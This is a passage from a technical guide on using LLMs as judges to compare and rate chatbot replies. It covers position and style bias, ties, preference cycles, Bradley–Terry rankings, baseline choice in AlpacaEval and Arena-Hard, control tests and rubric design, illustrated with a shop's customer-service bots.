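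Some flips are normal when replies are close. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare all 15 pairs in both orders. The table shows the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts:

| | Answers from six different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
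| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people as well as the effect of order.

### When to allow a tie

Letting the judge call a tie when it can't separate two replies doesn't reliably make it more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, inconsistency between the two orders rose in six of the eight cases. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, it rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. Complete reversals fell to 12.8%, but on another 26.4% of pairs the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek almost never used the new option, yet its inconsistency with the article first rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

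Judges may also fail to call a tie when they should. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well. The judges called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, although they gave the two responses the same rating 85–93% of the time.

Zarei and colleagues got better results by combining the tie option with a written analysis. The judges assessed the summaries on four separate criteria and wrote about each summary before choosing. In all eight cases, inconsistency was 44–65% lower than when judges used the same criteria without the tie option or the written analysis.

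Much of this consistency came from ties, though. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51–67% of pairs and picked the same winner both times on only 9–29%. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show whether the ties were right.

The shop can still learn from ties, because a high share of them may mean that two bots are very similar. In Sood's data, the judge's ratings tied on 12 of 14 prompts when the responses came from two copies of the same system, but on only 2 of 20 when one system was deliberately unhelpful.

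The shop should allow ties when it wants to know how two bots compare, and count each tie as half a win for each bot. It can force a choice when it has to send one of the replies anyway. If it forces a choice but judges each pair in both orders, it can roughly treat a pair as tied when the verdict changes with the order.

### Style over substance

Style can also tip the choice, and here comparison may be worse than rating. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats on two sets of pairs. In 319 tricky pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other looked good but didn't. The other 1,131 were ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label:

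| Judge | Tricky pairs: ratings | Tricky pairs: comparison | Ordinary pairs: ratings | Ordinary pairs: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparison did worse than grading on the tricky pairs and better on the ordinary ones. Its advantage on the ordinary pairs is probably overstated, because the researchers used whole-number grades for those pairs, and such grades often tie. They used probability-weighted grades for the tricky pairs. As noted earlier, GPT-4o's ratings do nearly as well as its rankings on MT-Bench when the grades are probability-weighted.

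Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but picked it anyway. To fix this, they had the judge analyse each response separately and then use both analyses to make the comparison. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the tricky pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on the ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%.

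Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly. They had another model rewrite the response that a judge had rejected, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The judge then reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses, but in only 9% when it rated each one alone. Larger judges did no better. Llama 3.3 70B reversed its preference in 38% of comparisons, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 33%.

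A second experiment makes it unlikely that ratings changed less simply because they are less sensitive to everything. The researchers used responses that broke one, two or three formatting instructions, which a program could check. The judge usually identified the better response with either rating or comparison. When the worse response became more assertive, the accuracy of comparisons fell sharply, while that of ratings barely changed.

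All the judges in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o's small gap on the tricky pairs suggests that stronger judges are harder to fool.

The evidence on length bias is mixed. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner, but 57% once they held the summaries to a fixed length. A longer summary can contain more useful information, so not all of that difference is bias. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges.

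People may not respond to scoring and comparison the way LLM judges do. In *Peering Through Preferences*, human raters gave denser responses higher scores, but preferred accuracy when they compared two responses. The format also changed which of two systems did better. If the shop wants to check a judge that compares replies, its staff should therefore compare replies too.

For ranking tasks, Padolsey recommends rating outputs against well-defined criteria, because a ranking built from comparisons inherits their biases. In one test, a ranking of haikus changed a lot when only the comparison prompt changed. That doesn't by itself favor ratings, which also shifted with the prompt and the scale in his tests. The experiments on style support his advice better, at least when a bad reply can sound good. The shop can get some of the benefits of both formats by running the yes/no policy check on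 every reply and comparing only those that pass.

### Ranking a whole list at once

Ranking five replies in one call is much cheaper than comparing them in pairs, and it did slightly better than rating in the search experiments described earlier. But the order in which the judge puts two replies can depend on the other replies in the list.

Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. The 70B model reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases when the third response came last in the prompt and in 13.5% when it came first. The 8B model did so in 10.5% and 17.0% of cases. So if the shop removes one reply from a list, the judge may rank the remaining replies in a different order.

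Position bias is also harder to remove from a list, because five replies can be arranged in 120 orders and two replies in only two. The shop can shuffle the list several times and average each reply's rank, although this gives up some of the savings.

### When preferences go in circles

With separate comparisons, the judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can satisfy all three verdicts.

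*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles among three systems' responses to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when all three systems were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%. That is close to the 25% expected if a coin flip decided each of the three comparisons, since two of the eight possible results are cycles.

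Cycles largely disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rates for 20 systems contained no cycles. Position bias was one cause of the cycles on individual instructions, but not the only one.

Zarei and colleagues checked for cycles only in sets of three where the judge had picked the same winner of each pair in both orders. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, but the filter had removed more than half of all sets for every judge, and up to 85% for one.

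The results from Feng and colleagues also suggest that the order in which answers are presented causes more inconsistency than cycles do. For each question, they calculated the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking of the six answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, on answers from a single model, the average was 4.08 out of 30. Its verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.33 changes per question for cycles and other contradictions.

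### Turning comparisons into a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model turns a set of comparisons into one strength for each system, written β. It assumes that the chance of system i beating system j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

If the strengths are equal, each system has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger system a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

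Suppose the shop adds a third, cheaper bot and compares each pair of bots on 100 questions. After it counts each tie as half a win, the results are:

| Pair | Observed wins | Wins predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| New bot against old bot | 70–30 | 67–33 |
| Old bot against cheap bot | 60–40 | 57–43 |
| New bot against cheap bot | 70–30 | 73–27 |

The best-fitting strengths are those that make the observed results most likely. With these strengths, each bot's predicted total equals its actual total, which is 140 for the new bot, 90 for the old one and 70 for the cheap one. If we set the cheap bot's strength to 0, the old bot's is 0.28 and the new bot's is 0.99. The formula then gives the new bot a 67% chance of beating the old one, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.71)) ≈ 0.67.

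We could have set the cheap bot's strength to any number, because only the differences between strengths matter. A strength therefore can't show whether a bot is good enough. The model also can't represent a cycle. If three bots each beat the next 60–40 in a circle, all three would get the same strength and the model would predict 50–50 for every pair. The shop should compare the predictions with the actual results, since a large gap means the ranking leaves something out.

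Many leaderboards convert these strengths to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. One unit of strength is about 174 Elo points, so the new bot would be about 172 points ahead of the cheap one.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs among n outputs is n(n − 1) / 2. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, which take 90 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. If the shop had ten bots and 200 questions, comparing every pair this way would take 18,000 calls, and rating each answer once would take 2,000.

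This can still be affordable with a cheap judge. Feng and colleagues put the cost of 19,500 comparisons at less than $7 for a model priced at $0.15 per million input tokens. Norman and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million, which would make it roughly 33 times as expensive.

The shop can also skip many of the pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model only needs enough comparisons to connect all the systems. To add a new system to an existing ranking, Xu and colleagues suggest using the results so far to choose opponents close to its likely position. With 20 systems, the new one faces five opponents instead of 19, and the ranking is almost as good as with a full tournament.

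If the shop only needs the best of ten replies, a knockout takes nine comparisons, or 18 calls when each pair is run in both orders. However, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best reply.

Another option is to rate everything once and spend extra calls only on the leaders. Landesberg tried this on 500 prompts with four responses each:

| Method | Calls per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each response once | 4 | 48.4% |
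| Rate each response once, then rate the top two again if they are close | 7.7 | 51.0% |
| Rate each response five times | 20 | 51.4% |

The second method got most of the benefit of the third with less than half the calls. The shop could also compare the top two replies directly in both orders, which would take two extra calls, but Landesberg's experiment didn't test that version.

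## Measuring against a baseline output

Advice to "use a baseline" can mean any of three things:

- A fixed rival is a system whose outputs the judge compares with those of every other system.
- A graded sample is an output that the designer puts in the judge's prompt together with its grade, to show what the grade means.
- A control is an output, or a pair of outputs, for which the designer already knows the right verdict. It tests the judge rather than the systems.

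### Comparing every system with one rival

The shop's old bot is an obvious fixed rival. The judge compares each new version's replies with the old bot's replies to the same 200 questions, and the shop calculates a win rate:

win rate = (wins + ties / 2) / comparisons

Suppose a new bot wins on 96 questions, ties on 40 and loses on 64. Its win rate is (96 + 20) / 200, or 58%. The usual formula for a share gives a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.035, so the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 65%. That is slightly too wide, because the formula treats every result as a win or a loss. Accounting for ties narrows it to 52% to 64%. The new bot is probably better, but the shop can't tell whether it is slightly better or much better. The shop would need up to 375 questions to narrow the interval to 5 points either way.

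Using a fixed baseline reduces the number of calls. In the earlier example with ten bots, comparing nine of them with the tenth takes 3,600 calls instead of 18,000. However, the judge never compares the new bots with each other. If one version wins 58% of its comparisons with the old bot and another wins 55%, the shop has only indirect evidence about which of the two is better.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

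AlpacaEval is one of two benchmarks that made this design popular. It has 805 instructions, and its second version used GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the new model's response is better than the baseline's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Developers soon found that longer responses scored higher. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. They also tested a correction. The table shows each win rate before and after it:

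| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

The correction uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's preference from three things: which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the baseline response, and how hard the instruction is. The researchers then set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose the regression gives a new model 0.2 for quality and 0.5 for its longer response to a typical instruction. Its predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)), or 67%. Without the length term, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%.

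The correction worked much better for some models than for others. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed versions fell from 41 points to 10, but Claude 2.1's fell only from 15 to 12. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a fuller answer can be a better one. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. Developers could still influence the corrected score, though. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by asking the model for answers of different lengths.

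Using GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline also raises the worry that it favored its own writing. When Dubois and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges instead, five models stayed in the same order, but their win rates changed. Mistral Large's win rate rose from 33% to 46% when it judged itself, although it gave the other models higher win rates too.

Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected from Chatbot Arena in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The baseline answers come from an early version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer first and then gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair in both orders. To get a 95% confidence interval for the scores, the researchers resample the verdicts with replacement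 100 times, recalculate the scores each time and take the middle 95% of the results.

The correction accounts for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8.

#### What has changed since

Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3-mini as the baseline for its 500 difficult prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for its 250 creative-writing prompts. The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. *RLBFF* (2025) points out that with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the top seven models were all from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated only slightly above GPT-4.1-mini. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 1st and GPT-4.1-mini ranked 34th.

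The style correction was also hard to reproduce. The official leaderboard gave DeepSeek-R1 58.0 and QwQ-32B 43.5, but *RLBFF* reports 50.1 and 35.6 from running the recommended script on the same verdicts. Both scores were 7.9 points lower, so the gap between the models stayed at 14.5 points. Uncorrected scores were the same on every computer the researchers tried.

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to the fixed rival. Its software takes prompts and responses from past Chatbot Arena votes, has a judge compare a new model with the many models that took part, and converts the results to an Elo rating. In a test where the judge replaced the human votes in comparisons among 20 models, the ratings differed from the human ones by 54 Elo points on average. A 54-point lead corresponds to a 58% win rate, so errors of this size could hide an improvement as large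 as the shop's.

### How the choice of rival changes the result

A rival that is much stronger or weaker than the other systems wastes comparisons. Suppose the shop compares 20 bots with a rival on one question. If ten beat it, the question separates each of those ten from each of the other ten, which is 100 of the 190 pairs of bots. If only two beat it, the question separates 2 × 18 = 36 pairs, and if none do, it separates no pairs.

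Small models show the effect on Arena-Hard v2.0. Lushtaku and colleagues ran the same models through three benchmarks with the same judge:

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78% | 81% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 54% | 53% | 15% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 28% | 24% | 4% |
| Tiny Aya Global 3.35B | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| Apertus 8B | 9% | 13% | 2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 9% | 7% | 1% |

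The last four models span 19 points on AlpacaEval but only 3 on Arena-Hard v2.0. The two benchmarks use different prompts as well as different baselines, so the baselines may not fully explain the gap. In *RSI Arena* (2026), 12 models scored between 0.6 and 12.0 on Arena-Hard v2.0. Five of them scored between 4.9 and 5.9, a difference of seven or eight wins in 750.

#### Changing only the rival

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of baseline model affects the ranking. The researchers took 22 models' responses to the Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts and had five judges compare every pair of models, for more than 866,000 comparisons in all. This let them pick any model as the baseline, rank the models using only comparisons with it, and check that ranking against the one from all the pairs.

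With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. Ranking models against it put only 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 21 pairs wrong. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was nearly as bad, with 20.

As the baseline, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, which left fewer prompts that could help rank those models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline, counting a slight loss and a clear loss as different. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini. Differences in this share explained about 60% of the variation in how well each baseline worked for ranking the models.

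They also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The best and worst rivals differed by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When they used all the pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. They conclude that choosing the rival matters about as much as choosing the judge. That may overstate the rival's importance, because the best and worst of 22 rivals will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

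Uninformative prompts also mean that the designer needs more of them. The table shows how many prompts it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting that one system is better than another, when the judge compares each with the same rival:

| Split between the two systems on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
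| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Even with the best choice of baseline, Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few to detect a 55–45 split reliably. With 200 questions and its old bot as the baseline, the shop could detect a 65–35 split between two new versions, but probably not a 60–40 split. A test that accounts for the size of each win needs fewer prompts. In a simulation where 54% of prompts were informative, it cut the number needed to detect a 55–45 split from 1,143 to 930.

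#### When two rivals give two orders

Another problem is that preference cycles make the ranking depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the judge prefers bot A to bot B, B to C, and C to A. With B as the baseline, A wins and C loses, so the ranking is A, B, C. With C as the baseline, B wins and A loses, so the ranking is B, C, A, which moves A from first to last.

Changing the baseline can change the ranking even without a cycle, because two systems' win rate against each other doesn't always predict how they will compare against a third. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues on AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other. We would therefore expect them to beat Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%. A four-point discrepancy is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched systems.

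Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank between any two rankings. Counting exact matches makes the rankings look less alike than they are, because one swap between neighbours changes two ranks.

Comparing every pair of models, instead of comparing each model with a baseline, gave a modest improvement. With the length correction, AlpacaEval's ranking differed from Chatbot Arena's on 17 of the 190 pairs, and the ranking from a full tournament differed on 13.

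#### Choosing a rival

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline if there is one, and drawing conclusions only about how each system compares with it. The shop wants to know whether a new bot should replace its old one, so the old bot is the natural baseline. For up to three systems with no natural baseline, they recommend comparing every pair, which requires no more comparisons than testing each system against an outside system.

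To rank four or more systems, they suggest using a middling rival and running a small trial first. In their experiment, ten prompts and three models were enough to estimate how informative each rival would be, and the estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results. Which rival is middling depends on the systems being compared. As the shop's bots improve, the old bot will eventually lose nearly every comparison, and the shop will need a stronger rival. It should then run one version against both rivals, because a 55% win rate against the new rival can't be compared directly with 90% against the old one.

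The shop should also save the old bot's replies and reuse them. If it generates new ones each time, a change in the old bot's software could look like a change in the new bot's quality.

### Giving the judge a graded sample

A judge that rates one reply at a time has to rely on its own idea of what a 3 is. A graded sample gives it something to compare with. The shop could add this to its prompt:

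> Here is a reply that deserves a 3. Customer: "I bought these shoes 40 days ago. Can I return them?" Reply: "No. We only give refunds within 30 days of purchase." The reply is correct but doesn't tell the customer what else they can do.

A reply that is just as accurate and also suggests reselling the shoes or contacting the manufacturer should now get more than a 3. But one sample fixes only one point on the scale. If the shop sends every reply below 3 to staff, it would do better to show the judge a strong 2 and a weak 3, because together they mark the cutoff.

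The judge may mistakenly score a reply on how much it resembles the sample. This sample is short, starts with "No" and is about shoes, but none of those features is the reason for its grade. The judge might give a 3 to other curt refusals, including wrong ones, or to a reply that copies the sample's wording but says 60 days.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes worked examples as a way to calibrate a judge's decision style, and reference answers as a way to reduce variance and discourage the judge from favouring wordy answers. Its experiments use pairwise comparison, so they don't show whether giving the judge a graded sample makes ratings more consistent or biases them towards outputs that resemble the sample.

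The shop can test whether a sample reply fixes the meaning of the scale or leads the judge to match surface features. Staff grade 60 replies and pick two others as samples. Both samples deserve a 3, but one is short and about shoes, and the other is long and about a late parcel. The judge grades the 60 replies once with no sample, once with the short sample and once with the long one. If the samples fix the meaning of the scale, both should bring the judge's grades closer to the staff's. If the judge is matching surface features, replies similar in length to the sample will get grades closer to 3.

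### Testing the judge with controls

Controls test the whole setup, including the prompt and the code that labels the replies and reads the verdicts. They can expose a fault, but measuring how often the judge is wrong about ordinary replies requires human labels.

#### The baseline against itself

The simplest control is to show the judge the same reply as both A and B. The judge should call a tie if ties are allowed, and otherwise pick each position about half the time.

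If each pair runs in both orders, the win rate is 50% even for a judge that always picks A, so the shop has to count how often the judge picks A. If it picks A in 150 of 200 comparisons between identical replies, it has a strong position bias when the replies don't differ.

A stricter control is to run the old bot twice on the same questions and compare the two sets of replies. The expected win rate is again 50%, and with 200 questions and no ties it should fall between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. If one set wins 65%, the two runs probably differed in some way, such as a length limit cutting off some replies in one of them.

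Small samples make this control almost useless. Sood reports that one system beat a copy of itself on 57% of 14 prompts, according to the reference scores. With so few prompts, any win rate from 24% to 76% would be unsurprising.

#### A deliberately bad output

The judge should nearly always reject an output that the designer has made worse on purpose. The shop could take 20 correct replies and change "30 days" to "60 days", then add some blank replies and some that answer a different customer's question. How the judge fails is a clue to the cause:

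- If the blank replies win almost every time, the code has probably mixed up the labels and is giving A's wins to B.
- If the judge rejects the blank and off-topic replies but accepts the 60-day ones, the refund policy may be missing from its prompt, or the judge may be rewarding fluent writing.
- If it gives good and bad replies the same rating, the scale is too coarse or the judge can't see the difference.

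Passing an easy control is little evidence that a judge can make closer comparisons. In Sood's data, the judge was right all 18 times it picked a winner between an ordinary response and a deliberately unhelpful one. With a more similar system, it called a tie on 9 of 15 prompts and was right on only 4 of the other 6.

The shop should therefore keep its control pairs out of the main result. If the judge is right on 70% of 180 ordinary pairs and on all 20 control pairs, including the controls raises its measured accuracy to 73%. The 500 easy pairs in Landesberg's test raised the overall figures in the same way.

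Bad outputs can also be used to test a length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters and left intact only some that were much better than the rival's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, appropriately low for such poor responses. An early version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the responses' short length. Adding a penalty for large length effects brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

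#### A judge that ignores the content

Before trusting an agreement figure, the shop should work out what a judge would score by giving the same answer every time. An early version of the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues always put the correct response first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. Most judges also got a perfect consistency score, which reflected the layout rather than their judgment. The researchers withdrew that version and now show every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 50%.

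A 50% win rate between two bots doesn't prove that they are equally good, because the judge may have just repeated one answer. The counts of wins, ties and flipped verdicts can reveal this.

Simple rules that ignore quality are also useful baselines. People chose the longer response in about 70% of the votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues took from MT-Bench, so a program that only counts words would agree with them on about 70% of pairs. A judge that reaches 72% may not be doing much more than counting words.

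To find out, the shop can split the pairs by whether staff preferred the longer or the shorter reply. Suppose they preferred the longer one in 70 of 100 pairs, and two judges each agree with them on 72:

| | Staff preferred the longer reply (70 pairs) | Staff preferred the shorter reply (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A agrees | 68 | 4 |
| Judge B agrees | 51 | 21 |

Judge A is mostly picking the longer reply. Judge B makes just as many mistakes, but it agrees with staff about equally often in both groups, so length can't explain its verdicts.

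## Writing criteria and examples into the prompt

Stating explicit criteria in the prompt makes the judge apply the designer's standard of quality instead of the one it learned in training. If a shop only asks whether a reply is "good", the judge may favor long, warm replies when the shop wants short ones that get the refund policy right.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose the shop's criterion is "The reply is helpful." A customer writes that a parcel hasn't arrived, and the bot answers, "I'm so sorry! Please contact the courier." One member of staff passes this reply because it suggests something to do. Another fails it because the customer doesn't know which courier has the parcel. Both readings are reasonable, so the criterion needs work:

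1. Name one thing that a helpful reply does. The shop already checks separately whether the reply answers the question, so it chooses "The reply tells the customer what to do next." The two members of staff now agree about replies that only apologise, but they still disagree about the courier.
2. Describe what to look for. The shop changes the criterion to "The reply names a specific action and includes what the customer needs to take it." Both now fail the reply about the courier. But they disagree about "Your refund went through this morning", because that customer doesn't need to do anything.
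3. Settle the borderline cases and give examples of them.

The final version could look like this:

> Does the reply give the customer a usable next step? Answer YES if it names a specific action and includes what the customer needs to take it, such as a link, a phone number or a deadline. Also answer YES if the customer doesn't need to do anything and the reply makes that clear. Otherwise, answer NO. Example of YES: "Your refund went through this morning, so you don't need to do anything." Example of NO: "Please contact the courier."

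To test the criteria, two staff members apply them separately to 30 replies and discuss every disagreement. If a rule would settle a disagreement, they add it. They then try the new version on 30 different replies, because rules written for the first 30 will fit those.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses five LLM judges, aims for criteria that are clear, measurable and independent of each other, and that each test exactly one thing. The shop's new criterion roughly fits that description. It leaves out whether the reply gets the refund policy right, because another check covers that.

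A list of criteria can still be vague. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends replacing "Is Response A or Response B better?" with a request for scores on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. That is an improvement, but two people could disagree about whether a reply is concise enough, or about which matters more when completeness and conciseness conflict.

### What a longer prompt changed

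Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the exam task described earlier to test the effect of prompt detail. In that task, judges could see the verified answers and marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very hard questions. The 60 designs covered every combination of ten judges, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers).

The minimal prompt contained only a basic instruction. The medium one added more detailed instructions and four examples. The long one had a set of principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts, and the errors work out as follows:

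| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Share of errors that passed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Medium | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Accuracy averaged 96.5% across the 60 designs. More detailed prompts barely changed it, but they made the judges much less lenient. With the long prompt, the judges passed 81 fewer wrong answers and failed 150 more correct ones than with the minimal prompt.

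A prompt that produces more errors can still cost less. In the earlier example, passing a bad reply cost the shop $20 and failing a good one cost $4. At those rates, the minimal prompt's errors would cost $6,904 and the long prompt's would cost $5,884.

The long prompt also changed the criterion. Judges had to fail an answer if its reasoning had a critical error, even if the final answer looked right. So some of the 226 "correct answers failed" may be cases where the judge followed this instruction.

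#### Where the correct labels came from

The judges supplied most of the labels. If at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed about an answer, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, and the researchers resolved the other 47 by hand. All the designs agreed on 429 answers, so none could be wrong there by this standard. If the majority was too lenient about an answer, a stricter judge that failed it would count as wrong.

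The 47 hand-labelled answers are a more independent test, but they are also the hardest cases. Average accuracy on them was only 64.4%, and the long prompt did better than the minimal one (66.3% against 61.8%). The long prompt's extra errors all came from the 124 answers on which the designs almost agreed, where errors rose from 47 to 159.

Two judges also had a large effect on the totals. Together, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra made 54 errors with the minimal prompt and 154 with the long one. The other eight judges' errors fell from 352 to 321.

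Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort. They also recommend checking which kind of error a judge makes. Their results support short prompts for tasks like theirs, where the judge has a verified answer to compare with. The results are weaker evidence for a task like the shop's, which may have many good replies and no reference answer.

#### Reasoning effort and the choice of judge

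Lowering the reasoning effort barely changed the results. Accuracy went from 96.5% at the default setting to 96.4%, the share of errors that passed a wrong answer went from 69.2% to 66.9%, and 2% of verdicts changed. This may be because the judges mostly had to compare two answers rather than solve the problems.

The choice of judge mattered more. Wrong answers marked correct made up 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient because a related model wrote the answers, but the experiment can't confirm this because all the answers came from one model.

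### Other tests of detailed criteria

An older experiment also found that detail added little for a strong judge. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. One prompt asked only about quality, a second named the criterion, and a third also defined it and described each grade. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings:

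| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion gave GPT-4 Turbo almost all the benefit. The two smallest models gained more from the full rubric, but Phi-3 got worse with it.

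The benefit also depended on the criterion. For harmlessness, the average correlation rose from 0.486 with the quality-only prompt to 0.749 with the criterion's name and 0.928 with the full rubric. For insightfulness, the full rubric lowered it from 0.444 to 0.339. A full rubric tended to help with unusual criteria for stories, such as how surprising they were, but helped very little with familiar ones such as fluency.

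For qualities of the writing itself, the researchers matched human ratings more closely by measuring how predictable each text was to the model, without any judging prompt (a correlation of 0.51), than by prompting the model for scores (0.44). These models are more than two years old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges.

Yamauchi and colleagues found a larger effect, partly because their criteria were specific to each task. Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores by 0.075. Removing only the reference answer lowered it by 0.028, from 0.666 to 0.638. Removing both lowered it by 0.179, to 0.487, much more than the two separate losses combined. Without either, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell even further, from 0.641 to 0.346.

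So a reference answer and criteria can each partly make up for the absence of the other. This may help explain why prompt detail made so little difference to accuracy on the exam answers.

In a small test on chatbot dialogues, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found that detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to changes in the prompt but only marginally better at telling outputs apart.

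### When detail helps

Detail is most useful when the judge would otherwise have to guess what the designer wants:

- The property is subjective. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating experiment, the long prompt reduced the average error per sentence from 0.68 to 0.50 points for toxicity, but only from 0.39 to 0.36 for sentiment, on which people agreed more.
- The criterion depends on a house rule. No judge can work out from general knowledge that this shop counts the 30 days from purchase and not from delivery.
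- The case is borderline, like the bot's hint about exceptions in the earlier example.

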